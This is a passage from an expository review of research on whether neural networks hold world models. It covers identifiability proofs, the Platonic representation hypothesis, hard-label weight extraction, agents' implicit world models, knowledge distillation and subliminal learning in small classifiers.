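Networks fine-tuned to output the board often predicted one that was wrong in some squares but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. They seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as they needed to find legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues connect this with two studies from 2024, one on Othello by jylin04 and colleagues and one on arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues. Both found that networks compute with "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules that each apply in narrow circumstances. In Othello, such a rule might mark one particular square as captured whenever a disc lands on a specific square nearby.

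Local rules are compatible with the earlier finding that editing the board in a network's hidden layers changes its predicted moves, because many narrow rules can together compute a board that later layers then use. Such a board may be reliable only in the kinds of positions for which training produced rules. The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models. The one trained on championship games did badly on the compression and distinction tests and failed immediately when forced into unusual moves. The one trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and made almost no illegal moves after any such disruption.

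### A world model other than the expected one

Defenders of world models reply that these tests check for one particular model and may miss another. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) re-examined the planet experiment. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from data which positions are close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear function of the token vectors predicted the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is too inaccurate for calculating distances, let alone forces.

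Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions | R² of probes for force | R² of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks given a long history of the planet's positions represented its elliptical orbit, as Johannes Kepler described it, while those given only two positions represented Newton's force. The long-history networks also predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing a network by its accuracy would have picked one that represented the force less well.

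The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. Over a short time step, a planet's next position is roughly twice its present position minus its previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network given those two positions can therefore predict the next one easily by computing the force. The experiment was also simpler than the original and used only probes. Still, it shows that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may have a good model of something else.

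The graded definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg supports a similar reply. On their account, the taxi model can have a world model of the current intersection, which a linear probe finds, without having one of the street map. A BagNet could have world models of eyes and wheels. The faint patterns studied by Ilyas and colleagues would not qualify, because no person can describe what they track. The disagreement is then partly one of degree, but the sceptics' practical warning still applies, because a partial model can fail when a task depends on the missing part.

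More varied training may also produce more unified models. The taxi model trained on random routes was exposed to far more of the city's possible turns than the one trained on shortest routes, and it matched the real map much more closely. It was also a larger network trained on many more examples, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

### Whether networks converge on a shared picture

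Some researchers expect all networks to develop similar representations as they get larger and train on more varied data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, even when some are trained on images and others on text. They suggested that this happens because the networks all learn from the same underlying reality. If so, a good enough network would have a model of that reality.

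Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures closest to it in an image network's representation and the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model's. The score was the average share of picture-caption pairs that appeared in both lists, and it was higher for more capable language models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrows this claim considerably. It shows that some measures of similarity rise automatically with network size, because wider layers produce more chance agreement and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data gave. After the correction, the correlation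 between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on how close they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each representation by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also grew with the networks' ability, but the trend flattened when the links also had to match in length.

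Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for agreement between images and text on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An image network could then find cars in the same pose, while a language model found captions about the same make of car. Agreement between two image networks stayed high, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. Chance agreement is far lower in the larger collection, and 0.008 is still hundreds of times above it, so images and text do share broad categories. Agreement had risen with language ability, but the rise levelled off for recent models.

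In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, from October 2026, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that more scale will not close the gap. They use analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", which hold in a representation if

v(king) − v(queen) ≈ v(man) − v(woman)

where v is the vector for a concept. A linear map preserves such equations, so if an analogy holds in text but not in images, no linear map can translate all four concepts from one to the other. Text models had the right answer among their ten best candidates more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45% of the time. The analogies came from a collection made for text, and some involve countries and capitals, which are hard to photograph. That makes the test hard on image models, but it also supports the researchers' explanation, which is that pictures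 and words contain different information.

Opinion is still divided. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but accepts that the link with performance holds only for shared neighbours. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the similarity on that measure must therefore come from the architecture.

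Convergence also would not prove that networks share a picture of the world that people would recognise. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues found a likely reason. They trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Networks trained separately on similar photographs had apparently picked up the same faint patterns.

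## Do outputs determine the internal representation?

Mathematical results seem to conflict on whether outputs determine the internal representation. One proof shows that a network's outputs can stay exactly the same while the information in its hidden layer changes. Yet cryptographers have recovered nearly a million weights of an image classifier from its labels alone, and the weights determine every number in its hidden layers.

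Both results are correct because they make different assumptions. A property of a network is identifiable if all admissible networks that produce the same observations share it. Identifiability therefore depends on which networks are admissible, and on whether we observe labels, probabilities or something richer. For example, if we knew that a HappyFaces classifier was one of two networks, one that uses the face and one that uses the word, its output for a single smiling face marked SAD would determine its hidden layers. If any network is admissible, even the outputs for every possible input may not determine them.

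### Adding information that the head ignores

The negative result comes from Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*. Split a network into an encoder h and a head c, so that its output for an input x is c(h(x)). Now pick any other quantity q(x), such as the amount of ink in a handwritten digit, and build a second network with

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c′(u, v) = c(u)

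The new encoder appends q to the representation and the new head ignores it. For every input x,

c′(h′(x)) = c′(h(x), q(x)) = c(h(x))

The two networks give the same logits for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart, but only the second is certain to represent q. Similarly, if someone claims that a network has discarded information about which hospital took an X-ray, or that it represents a photograph and its mirror image identically, we can append a q to the network's representation that makes the claim false without changing any output.

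Sevetlidis demonstrated this on trained networks. One classified celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as smiling or not smiling, with 93.0% accuracy. Its last hidden layer had 512 numbers. CelebA also records 39 other attributes of each face, and Sevetlidis appended these one at a time as a 513th number. Linear probes then recovered every appended attribute perfectly. Without the extra number, their scores had ranged from 0.68 for big lips to 0.98 for baldness, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Appending a random number instead made no difference. In PACS, a dataset of pictures of objects in four styles, appending the style raised a probe's accuracy from 94.9% to 100%.

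These increases were inevitable because the probe was given the answer. The figures from before the change are more informative. A probe could already read a picture's style almost perfectly from the PACS network, though nobody had trained the network to report it. A technical objection to the demonstration is that the appended attributes came from human annotations, so the enlarged network was no longer a function of the photograph alone. Sevetlidis acknowledges this and treats the annotations as an additional input.

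In a comparison closer to ordinary practice, Sevetlidis trained networks in several ways on Waterbirds, the data set in which most birds appear against a matching background, and selected versions that performed about equally well. The table gives averages over ten runs. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the representation varies. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the network is least accurate.

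| Training | Accuracy | Probe for background | Effective rank | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 | 59.0% |
| Narrow layer | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 | 55.2% |
| Narrow layer with noise | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 | 54.5% |
| Penalty for reacting to small image changes | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 | 63.1% |
| Pulling pictures of one class together | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 | 60.0% |

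Accuracy varied by little more than a point while the effective rank varied almost twentyfold, so we can infer very little about the shape of a representation from accuracy. This result is weaker than the proof because the networks' outputs were not identical (last column). The results also don't support the idea that a network relies less on the background when it holds less information about it. The networks with narrow layers held the least background information and did worst on the hardest group, although results for that group varied by 7 to 12 points between runs.

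An obvious objection to the proof is that training may never produce a network with a useless number attached. Sevetlidis accepts that the proof applies only where such networks are allowed, and shows how restrictions can change the result. Suppose we allow only heads that give different outputs for different representations, which rules out the head that ignores q. If mirroring a photograph never changes the output of such a network, we can infer that it never changes the hidden layer's representation either.

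But we can't assume that trained networks satisfy a restriction like this. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to compare the first letters of strings, and the networks also kept track of a randomly inserted *c* that was no use for the task. Anyone who infers representations from outputs has to explain why they can exclude networks of this kind.

### What full probabilities determine

One way to exclude them is to require that the head use every direction of the representation. The full probabilities then determine the last hidden layer up to a linear transformation. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published a version of this theorem in 2020, and it can be derived in a few lines.

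Let f(x) be the last representation, with M numbers, and let g(y) be the head's weights for label y. The logit for y is then f(x) · g(y). Softmax divides every label's score by the same sum, which cancels when we compare y with a reference label y₀:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose that a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The left-hand side is then the same for both networks, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Choose M labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Stack these differences as the rows of a square matrix L, and stack the second network's differences for the same labels as L′. Then

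L f(x) = L′ f′(x), and therefore f(x) = L⁻¹L′ f′(x)

The matrix L⁻¹L′ doesn't depend on x, so the same linear transformation turns the second network's representation of any input into the first network's representation of that input. If the first network's representations also vary in all M directions, the transformation is invertible.

For example, suppose there are three labels and two hidden numbers, and the rows of L are (2, 1) and (0, 1). If the log-odds for some input are 5 and 1, the second row gives a second hidden number of 1, and the first row then gives a first hidden number of 2. An outsider who sees only probabilities doesn't know L, and any other invertible matrix would fit the same log-odds with different hidden numbers. The probabilities therefore determine the hidden numbers up to an invertible linear transformation.

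Because the two networks' last layers differ only by a linear transformation, if a linear probe can read a property from one, a suitably transformed probe can read it equally well from the other. The output probabilities therefore determine what linear probes can find in the last layer, but not which input makes a particular hidden unit respond most, or which of three pictures is represented as least like the other two, because a linear transformation can change both.

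The theorem is consistent with the augmentation argument because the augmented network doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The network's head gives the appended number a weight of zero for every label, so the differences between the labels' weight vectors can't span the whole space.

Many ordinary classifiers also fail the condition because they have too few labels. With k labels, there are at most k − 1 independent differences. A classifier with 10 labels and 512 numbers in its last layer has at most 9, so there are at least 503 directions in which the representation can change without affecting any probability. The smile detector has two labels, so at least 511 of its 512 directions have no effect on its probabilities. For an ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50, with 1,000 labels and 2,048 numbers in that layer, the same is true of at least 1,049 directions.

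Language models such as Gemma 2 have enough labels for the theorem because their vocabularies contain far more tokens than a hidden layer has numbers. But the theorem assumes that the observer receives the probability of every token, and it covers only the last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

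### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

In practice, two separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that networks with similar probabilities need not have similar representations. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities, p and p′, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p / p′) over all labels, averaged over inputs. It is zero when the probabilities are equal.

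This measure gives little weight to labels to which both networks assign low probability. Suppose that two classifiers each give a photograph a probability of 0.9998 for "cat". The first gives "dog" 0.000199 and "ship" 0.000001, and the second does the reverse. The divergence is only about 0.001. But the first network gives "dog" 199 times the probability of "ship" and the second gives the inverse ratio, so the two networks must place the photograph quite differently relative to those labels.

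The proof uses this on a larger scale. It starts with a network whose representations form one cluster per label, then builds a second network with the clusters in a different order. As the label vectors g(y) get longer, both networks give nearly all the probability to the same label and the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the clusters stay where they are. The table shows a simulation of such a pair. The similarity score is 1 if one representation is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if they have no linear relation.

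| Length of label vectors | Divergence | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only two numbers in the last layer so they could plot the clusters. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships. In another, with almost the same test loss, they lay between cars and horses. The similarity between the two networks' representations was 0.55. But the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal. The experiment shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem. Using only two dimensions for ten classes probably also made the order of the clusters matter more than in a normal network.

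A different measure of distance does give a guarantee. It compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, so unlikely labels count fully. If two networks are within ε on this measure, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is again the number of hidden numbers. The bound is informative only below 1, so ε must be below 0.25 for two hidden numbers and below about 0.001 for 512. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, which is too far for the bound to be informative.

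On small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure than narrower ones, and their representations were also more similar. Training may therefore tend to produce similar representations even when no theorem guarantees it.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

The stricter definition of a world model requires a classifier to recover the hidden variables that generated its data, such as an object's size and position. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier recovers these variables, up to a linear transformation, if the following conditions hold.

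- Each input comes from a point z on a sphere, whose d coordinates are the hidden factors. The process that turns z into an input is continuous and never turns two different points into the same input.
- Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its examples scatter around that centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). The number κ sets how tightly they cluster and is the same for every class.
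- The classes are equally common, and their centres differ in enough directions to span the space, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
- The encoder is continuous and outputs d numbers, and training has found the best possible value of the usual loss, cross-entropy, for the whole distribution of data.

The reason is nearly the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds between classes c and c₀ are κ(v_c − v_c₀) · z. A perfectly trained network has to reproduce them, so

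f(x) · (w_c − w_c₀) = κ(v_c − v_c₀) · z

where w_c is the head's weights for class c. Since the centres span the space, the earlier argument applies with z in place of the second network's representation, and f(x) must be a linear transformation of z. The labels don't have to name any of the factors. A network that only has to tell cups from bowls can learn about size if cups and bowls tend to differ in size.

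In simulations that met these conditions, with 5 factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the representation predicted the factors with an R² of 0.998. The R² fell to 0.972 with 10 factors and 0.821 with 20. It also fell to 0.655 when the examples clustered very tightly around their centres. Breaking the assumption about the shape of the clusters had little effect for one alternative distribution, with an R² of 0.996, but lowered the R² to 0.854 for another.

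Reizinger and colleagues also tested networks on rendered images whose factors, such as object size, were known. On the 3D Shapes dataset, they trained a convolutional network to predict an object's category. A linear function of the network's representation predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a linear function of the raw pixels.

The theorem can hardly explain this impressive result. The data set has only four shapes, so the probabilities can depend on at most three directions of the 512-number representation. Every shape comes in every size, so knowing the size doesn't directly help predict the shape. The network seems to have kept information about size for some other reason, perhaps because it is hard to recognise shapes at different sizes without computing something related to size. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much information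 a network may hold beyond what its outputs contain than of what those outputs determine.

In two ImageNet classifiers tested on ordinary photographs, a linear probe detected most of the factors that human annotators had marked, such as texture and shape, better than chance. Some factors, such as brightness, were just as easy to detect in the pixels or in an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues say that these factors are probably not the true variables behind the photographs.

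Nielsen and colleagues caution that the theorem describes a network at the exact minimum of the loss, which real training approaches but never reaches. They prove that two networks arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss can have very different representations.

### Where the boundary between two labels bends

For some networks, hard labels determine more about the internal representation than probabilities do, for geometric reasons, even though they contain much less information.

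In many networks, the hidden neurons replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. Within a region of inputs where no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, each label's logit is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The boundary between two labels, where their logits are equal, is therefore flat within each such region. It usually bends where it crosses into another region.

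Suppose a classifier has two inputs and one hidden neuron, and its star logit minus its moon logit is x₂ − max(0, x₁). Its decision boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 0 when x₁ is negative and the sloping line x₂ = x₁ when x₁ is positive, so it bends at x₁ = 0, where the neuron switches on. If the neuron computed max(0, x₁ − 3) instead, the bend would be at x₁ = 3. The bends depend on the weights of the hidden neurons, and two networks that give every point the same label have the same bends.

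In the 1990s Charles Fefferman proved that the complete outputs of networks with smooth S-shaped activation functions determine their architecture and weights, up to unavoidable symmetries. His proof used full numerical outputs and gave no practical way to find the weights.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recovered weights from labels alone. Their largest example was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier label-only attack had worked on networks with at most four hidden neurons.

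Some changes to the weights never affect the labels. For example, we can reorder the neurons in a layer, or double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. We can also multiply all the logits by ten, which keeps every label the same but makes the network's probabilities far more extreme. Labels can therefore leave the network's confidence unknown even when they reveal what each hidden neuron responds to, which the theorem about probabilities does not reveal.

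The result also has exceptions, which explain why it doesn't contradict the augmentation argument. Carlini and colleagues note that they cannot find the weights of a neuron that doesn't affect the boundary. A neuron that the head ignores is one example. The linear networks of Braun and colleagues, which compute the same function with very different hidden layers, have no ReLUs and so no bends. The two networks that draw the same skull are not a counterexample either, because their pictures match very closely but not exactly.

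Researchers disagree about how hard recovery is for deeper networks. Carlini and colleagues say that the number of labels and the computing time needed grow only polynomially with the number of neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, reply that this assumes every relevant neuron switches often enough to be observed. In accurate trained networks, they found neurons that were almost always on, and the number of inputs needed to see one of these switch grew exponentially with depth. Carlini and colleagues had regarded such problems as rare.

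The attack can ignore a neuron that is always off, since it never affects the output. But a neuron that is always on affects every later layer, and leaving it out causes errors that stop the attack from continuing. Ito and colleagues propose a workaround that reproduces the original outputs as long as these neurons stay in their usual states, though it does not necessarily recover the original weights.

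If two neurons in the same layer are active on every input, they pass on only two weighted sums, and the next layer can compute the same result from many other pairs of sums. Someone could therefore match every output of such a network and still have the wrong hidden layer.

Earlier attacks on convolutional networks required knowing the architecture in advance. In the newest work, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recover both the weights and the architecture, including the filter size and pooling method. They identified the exact architecture of every network they tested, whether they had logits or only labels.

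These results cover fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks that are tiny compared with a modern language model. They also depend on being able to submit any list of numbers as an input, and some of the bends may lie among inputs that no camera would produce. Sevetlidis, by contrast, counts two networks as equivalent if they agree on practically all inputs from the data distribution. Networks that agree on every realistic photograph could still have boundaries that bend in different places elsewhere.

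### What choices over many steps reveal

An agent's outputs are its actions, and what they reveal depends on how far ahead its goals reach. *General agents contain world models* assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and reach any state from any other. A policy maps the history so far and a goal to the next action. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order. For every goal up to depth n, the policy's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible, so δ limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one.

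Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer estimates a probability by offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 30% of attempts. One goal is to turn left first and then have at most k of 50 attempts succeed. The other is to turn right first and then have more than k of 50 succeed. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can do well only by choosing the more probable outcome at the start. A competent robot turns right if k is 5 and left if k is 25. Its choice switches near k = 15, so the observer estimates the probability as about 15 out of 50, or 30%.

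Each attempt takes two subgoals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result. The initial turn takes one more, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1. Substituting this for n gives a bound of √(P(1 − P)/N) divided by √(1 − δ). The numerator is the standard error of a proportion estimated from N trials. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.1.

| True probability P | Depth 2 | Depth 10 | Depth 100 |
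|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.248 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.148 | 0.049 | 0.015 |

At depth 2 the bound is useless, because guessing 0.5 without looking at the agent is never off by more than 0.5. At depth 100 the bound is informative for common events but not for rare ones. When the true probability is 0.01, an error of 0.015 is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could be this competent without having learned whether the event is possible.

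If all the goals concern only the next state, the policy doesn't reveal these probabilities, however good it is. A choice between two actions can show that one is more likely than the other to open the door, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The paper proves that no method can narrow down any single probability from a policy of this kind.

Experiments in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions suggest that the assumptions can be relaxed. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the condition on δ, but the extracted model's average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

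*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment's state and to agents that choose partly at random. Randomness raises the guaranteed bound on the estimate's error, from about 0.07 to 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals with 50 attempts. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

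An ordinary classifier has a single task, so it is closer to an agent with immediate goals, and there are no transitions to estimate. But for classifiers too, competence at many tasks reveals more than competence at one. Suppose developers reuse an encoder whose last layer has 512 numbers and attach a new ten-class head for each task. Each head makes at most nine more directions visible in the probabilities, so it would take at least 57 heads to make all 512 visible.

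The theorem may apply directly to a language model that works as an agent, if the model can achieve enough goals that take many steps. But this condition is demanding. The taxi model trained on shortest routes was very good at its narrow task without having an accurate map.

The theorem recovers a model of the environment, not a hidden layer, and its proof never refers to the agent's internal structure. A huge table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy it too, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would deny that a lookup table has a world model. The paper states that the policy encodes the model and that the agent might not use it, for example to plan.

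### From weights to what they represent

Suppose someone recovers every weight of the pneumonia classifier from its labels. They can then compute its hidden layers for any scan. But a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also requires a description of the world, such as "taken at hospital A", which the weights don't contain. Finding out whether a direction in a hidden layer tracks the hospital requires scans from known hospitals, and a probe trained on those scans has all the usual problems of probes.

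The Othello research shows that much can remain uncertain about a network's internal representation even when its weights are known. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained their network, so they knew every weight, and they had a complete record of the board for every game. They still missed the linear representation of the board that Nanda and colleagues later found, because they labelled the discs by colour instead of by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

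## What an error reveals as outputs become richer

Identifiability proofs usually assume an observer can collect outputs for as many inputs as they like. But someone investigating a fault often starts with one wrong answer, and what they can infer from it depends on what else the network returned.

Consider an invented example. A car's network receives a photograph of a stop sign and answers "speed limit". The stop sign has a sticker on it, and a speed-limit sign stands some way behind it. At least three things could have gone wrong:

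- The network misread the shape of the stop sign.
- It has learned that stickers mean speed limits, perhaps because many speed-limit signs in its training photographs had stickers.
- It classified the sign behind.

Suppose the three explanations are equally likely before we look at the output. The first number in each cell of the table is an invented likelihood, the probability of that output if the explanation is true. The second is the probability of the explanation given that row and all the rows above it.

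| The network returns | Misread shape | Sticker rule | Sign behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label "speed limit" | 0.3 → 14% | 0.9 → 43% | 0.9 → 43% |
| Scores that nearly tie with "stop" | 0.6 → 20% | 0.2 → 20% | 0.6 → 60% |
| A box around the stop sign | 0.95 → 46% | 0.95 → 46% | 0.05 → 7% |
| The text "STOP" | 0.2 → 18% | 0.9 → 81% | 0.05 → 1% |

The label is slight evidence against a misread shape, because a network that couldn't make out the shape might have chosen any of several other signs. A near tie is more likely when the shape is unclear or two signs are in view than when the network relies on a strong shortcut. The box then makes the sign behind an unlikely explanation, although it was the most likely one in the previous row. Finally, a network that could read the word "STOP" probably saw the sign well enough to recognise its shape, which leaves the sticker as the most likely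 explanation.

The calculation treats the outputs as independent evidence, so if the same fault affects both the box and the text, it counts that fault twice. The text may also come from a part of the network that has no influence on the label, as with the written critiques of reward models. If the true explanation is missing from the list, the 81% is meaningless. A second photograph, taken with the sticker peeled off, could provide more evidence than the last three rows combined, even if the network returned only a label for it.

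### Capacity and evidence

A label chosen from 1,000 options can carry at most log₂ 1,000 bits of information, or about 10. Richer outputs can carry much more, as shown here for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Output | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One of 1,000 labels | 10 bits |
| One box with its edges on pixel boundaries | 29 bits |
| 1,000 scores of 16 bits each | 16,000 bits |
| One of 15 classes for every pixel | 196,000 bits |

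A label usually carries far less information than the maximum possible. If a network is right 99% of the time, someone who already knows the right answer learns at most 0.18 bits from its label on average, because the label is nearly always the one they expected. A wrong label gives them at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is why investigators pay so much attention to errors.

But these figures measure how many different outputs are possible, and an output is evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations make it less likely. Telling three equally likely explanations apart takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so even a bare label has more than enough capacity. In the stop-sign example, the label can't distinguish the sticker rule from the sign behind because both explanations predict the same label.

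We can measure how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another by the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. The box was 19 times as likely under the sticker rule as under the sign-behind explanation, which is 4.2 bits of evidence. The scores can carry more than 500 times as much information as the box, but their near tie favoured the sign-behind explanation by a ratio of only 3, or 1.6 bits. The exact values of the other 998 scores added no evidence, because none of the three explanations predicted anything about them.

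### A digit that the student had never been shown

Another network may be able to use details of the scores that a person can't interpret. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small "student" network to match the scores of a large "teacher". They point out that the teacher's tiny probabilities for wrong answers contain information. For example, a network that classifies a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but a much higher one than "carrot".

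A student would normally learn little from these probabilities because they are so close to zero. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a teacher gives an image a probability of almost 1 of being a 2, 10⁻⁶ of being a 3, and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, 3 is half as probable as 2, and 7 is a little over a third as probable as 2. The order stays the same, but the student can now easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

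On a standard test of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's scores. The researchers then removed every 3 from a student's training images. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test. Most of its mistakes occurred because the constant that the network adds to the logit for 3 was too low, since 3 had never been the right answer in training. After the researchers raised this constant by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s.

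The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, so the correction required labelled 3s. But one constant can't describe the shape of a 3. The student must have learned that shape from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when it classified images of other digits.

Digits have a lot in common, so a student that knows nine of them may have already learned most of the tenth. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) removed this possibility by giving random points random labels. One point's label doesn't help to predict another's, so the teacher could only memorise them. The researchers trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. With three possible labels, a student trained on the labels alone got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while one trained on the teacher's scores got about 50% right.

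The effect was stronger in a second experiment, on addition modulo 113. The teacher learned 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers stopped its training before it learned the general rule. A student trained on the teacher's high-temperature scores for enough of those sums answered the rest of the 3,830 perfectly, although it had never seen them. On sums outside the teacher's training set, it did no better than the teacher. The student had acquired both the teacher's memorised answers and its limits from the scores. At low temperatures, where the scores are almost the same as hard labels, students no longer copied the teacher in this way.

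A network trained to match another network's scores can also learn to ignore what that network ignores. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), the teacher network had learned to ignore changes in colour. Students trained to match its scores also became less sensitive to colour, more so than students trained on artificial scores made from the correct labels.

These results concern what a network computes, not how, since a student can reproduce a teacher's answers with a different hidden layer. A classifier's scores on ordinary inputs may contain a lot of information about inputs an auditor doesn't have, though extracting it may require training a network instead of just reading the scores.

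### A skill passed on through unrelated outputs

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a digit classifier, the teacher, three outputs in addition to its ten logits. They trained it on digits using only the ten logits, so the extra outputs had no training targets. A student network then learned to match only those three outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student classified over 50% of the test digits correctly.

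In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the test 100 times with different random numbers. The students trained only on images of random noise, so they saw neither digits nor labels. Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% and averaged 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The student must start from the same random weights as the teacher. Li, Ying and colleagues tested this with a small network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). Students with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy, compared with 9.52% for students with other starting weights. When they allowed only the weights of the extra outputs to change, accuracy was again at chance, so the skill must pass through the hidden layer that both sets of outputs share.

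A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the extra outputs respond to each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs have moved by JΔ. A student at the same starting point takes a step to reduce this difference, which changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. To find out whether that step agrees with the teacher's change, we multiply the two together:

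Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If one small step had made the teacher better at digits, the student's step would make the student better at digits too, or at worst have no effect. If the student starts from different weights, the two matrices differ and the result is no longer a squared length.

Real training takes thousands of steps, so the argument might not apply. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the directions throughout training. The step that matched the extra outputs also improved digit recognition 78% of the time, but only slightly, because the two directions were almost at right angles. When the researchers removed the small shared component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The skill therefore comes from many tiny improvements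 that add up over training.

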